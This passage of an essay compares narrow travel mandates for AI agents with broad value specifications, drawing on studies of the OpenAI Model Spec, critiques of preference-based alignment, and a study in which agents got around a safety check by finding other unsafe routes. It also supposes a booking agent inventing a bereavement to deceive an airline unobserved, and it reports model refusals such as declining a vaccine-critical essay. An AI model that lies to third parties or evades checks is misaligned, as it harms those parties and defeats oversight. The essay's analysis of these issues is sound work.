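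| Scenarios (1,000 in each row) | All five answers pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the last column as the sign of a faulty specification, because if five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. Some of their cases support this. The Model Spec includes both safety restrictions and a principle of assuming that users have good intentions. When a request could serve either research or harm, answering breaks the restrictions and refusing breaks the principle. But five models from one company could also share a bad habit, so the column doesn't measure only contradictions.

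They also found gaps. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, some models only refused, while others also suggested safer forms of protection. The judges passed both kinds of answer, although the second is plainly more useful.

The judges themselves read the text differently. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of 5,000 answers, and o3 with 35.5%. One answer outlined a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy. The results can therefore depend heavily on which judges are used and how their verdicts are combined. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

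These rates come from requests that the researchers designed to cause conflict, so they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter such conflicts. They also apply to the 2025 Model Spec and models from that period, and later versions may have fixed some of the problems. Three of the five authors had Anthropic affiliations and were testing a competitor's document, although they say they chose it because there was no public alternative.

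Looking for disagreement between models also misses faults that they all share. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, even though the Model Spec has a principle to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Whether that refusal is a mistake depends on whether this principle or factual accuracy takes priority, and the researchers say the Model Spec doesn't settle that.

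*Mind the Gap* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that human raters and training algorithms have considerable discretion in filling such gaps, because they have to decide between conflicting or vague principles. Users never see those decisions. But when two entries in a travel mandate conflict, the agent can at least stop and ask the person who wrote them.

A mandate is also small enough to test thoroughly. The ten entries in the travel record form only 45 pairs, while the 3,307 values form about 5.5 million, of which the researchers sampled under 3%. A company could have a model write several awkward cases for each pair, such as a trip where the only flight in the same cabin lands after the meeting. The company could then settle any conflicts before the agent encounters them.

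### Are preferences the wrong target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection, that measuring preferences better would not be enough. It criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, which treats human behaviour as roughly maximising preferences, takes such maximising as the standard of rationality, and aims to satisfy one person's preferences or an aggregate of many people's.

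Some researchers argue that preferences come from values and reasons, and that people may have no settled preference when values conflict. A traveller might be unable to rank an important meeting against a child's first concert. A reward function has to give each a number, so it will rank them anyway. Preferences also depend on context and change as people learn.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the ratings used in RLHF often don't express preferences. A rater who answers "How well does this response follow the instructions?" is judging the response against a standard, which may have little to do with what the rater wants. Approval prompts can be ambiguous in the same way. A manager who clicks "approve" on a fare may mean that it complies with the policy or that it is a good idea, and a system that learns from the click should distinguish between the two.

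Instead, they propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate these standards. The traveller's agent would then act as a good travel assistant should, including towards the airline.

Defenders of preferences can reply that AI systems should follow the preferences a person would have with more information and reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but Gabriel's objection still applies, since a well-informed person can want to do harm. Defenders can also propose learning separate preferences for separate contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may be adequate for systems with limited scope, but it doesn't settle what a general assistant should do when contexts conflict.

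The hardest reply to answer seems to be that role standards need a source too. If employers, travellers and airlines negotiate what a good travel assistant does, each will argue for what it prefers, and someone has to decide whose arguments count. The critics could respond that negotiators have to give reasons others can accept, while adding up ratings doesn't require any reasons. That difference is real, but a powerful employer may get its way without good reasons.

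The dispute matters less for mandates than it might appear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions in narrow contexts, such as travel planning, where people face no sharp practical or moral dilemmas and are willing to trade one value against another. The concert is the kind of exception they have in mind, and a mandate can handle it by requiring the agent to ask.

### The two tasks side by side

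| | Travel mandate | Value specification |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One trip, or one kind of task | Everything the system might do |
| Duration | Until the trip ends or someone revokes it | Until the developer retrains the model |
| Whose intent counts | The traveller and the employer | Disputed: users, the developer and everyone the system affects |
| Who can correct it | The traveller or employer, within their authority | Mainly the developer |
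| Where enforcement happens | Partly outside the model, in a policy engine or payment network | Mostly inside the model, through training |
| How hard a system optimises against it | The agent searches for a plan that passes, then usually stops | Training adjusts the model towards a higher score over many steps |

The difference in duration is especially large for learned preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that preference training captures people's judgements at the time the developer collects the data, and the deployed model keeps following those judgements as people and the world change. A mandate can also go out of date, but the traveller can replace it the same day.

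The row on whose intent counts is partly a matter of convention. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses whether an assistant should serve only its user or also consider other people's preferences, goals and well-being. Naming the principals in a mandate doesn't fully settle this, because the agent affects the hotel clerk and the vendor whether or not the mandate mentions them.

The last row can also be falsely reassuring. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which a safety check blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated this study, and Hong and colleagues' checks caused no such collapse. But it does show that an agent can find ways around a narrow rule within a single task,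 without further training.

### Do narrow mandates avoid the value problem?

Someone could argue that a company doesn't need to solve value specification to use an agent safely. The mandate covers one trip, the principals are known, the agent asks when it is unsure, and the traveller can revoke its permission. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives assumes a machine that never stops optimising, but a booking agent does stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' concession about travel planning supports the same conclusion.

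This is persuasive for what the mandate covers. If the traveller and employer disagree about cabin class, neither has to decide what makes a good life.

The argument is much weaker for conduct the mandate doesn't cover. An agent that invents a bereavement may save the traveller $150 and satisfy every entry in the record. The traveller may never learn of the lie, and would then have no reason to revoke anything. The airline bears the cost but has no say in the mandate. The company could add a rule against lying, but it would also need rules about pressuring hotel staff, holding seats that other passengers need, and much else. A policy engine couldn't check most of them.

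In practice, the company depends on values that the developer has already trained into the model. In Chen's experiment, compaction greatly increased violations of organisation-specific rules but only slightly increased violations of general safety norms, which the models mostly followed without a reminder. A narrow mandate can therefore be short because the developer has already specified some of the values. If the company switches to a model with worse training, the same mandate may no longer protect it.

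### Does reading a mandate require shared values?

The opposite claim is that an agent can't understand even the narrowest mandate without shared values. Gabriel writes that understanding the intention behind an instruction may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Armstrong and Mindermann's result seems to support this, since an agent can't infer what a person wants from their behaviour without normative assumptions. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example needs to know that people don't want their vases broken.

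Some entries are plain counterexamples to the claim. A policy engine can check that $210 is more than $200 without any understanding of why people care about money. The claim's defenders could reply that people needed shared understanding to turn the wish into a number, which is true, but checking an amount against that number doesn't require it.

The claim also conflates knowing someone's values with sharing them. A travel agent who loves night flights can learn that a client hates them and book accordingly, and a con artist may understand a victim's values very well. An agent needs to know its principal's values to interpret instructions. Whether it also has to share them depends on how much discretion it has and whether anyone would notice if it misused that discretion. An agent that only predicts the traveller's wishes may be good enough if the traveller reviews every booking, but if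 it negotiates with a hotel unobserved, the traveller also needs it to act on those wishes.

A company can sort its rules by asking whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about a case because they care about different things. Whether a fare is within the $200 cap depends only on the facts, so a policy engine can enforce that rule. But people could easily disagree about whether 12.40 a.m. is "a reasonable hour" or whether exaggerating a hardship to the airline is acceptable. A person or a model needs to judge such cases, and the company should repeat its tests on them whenever it changes models.
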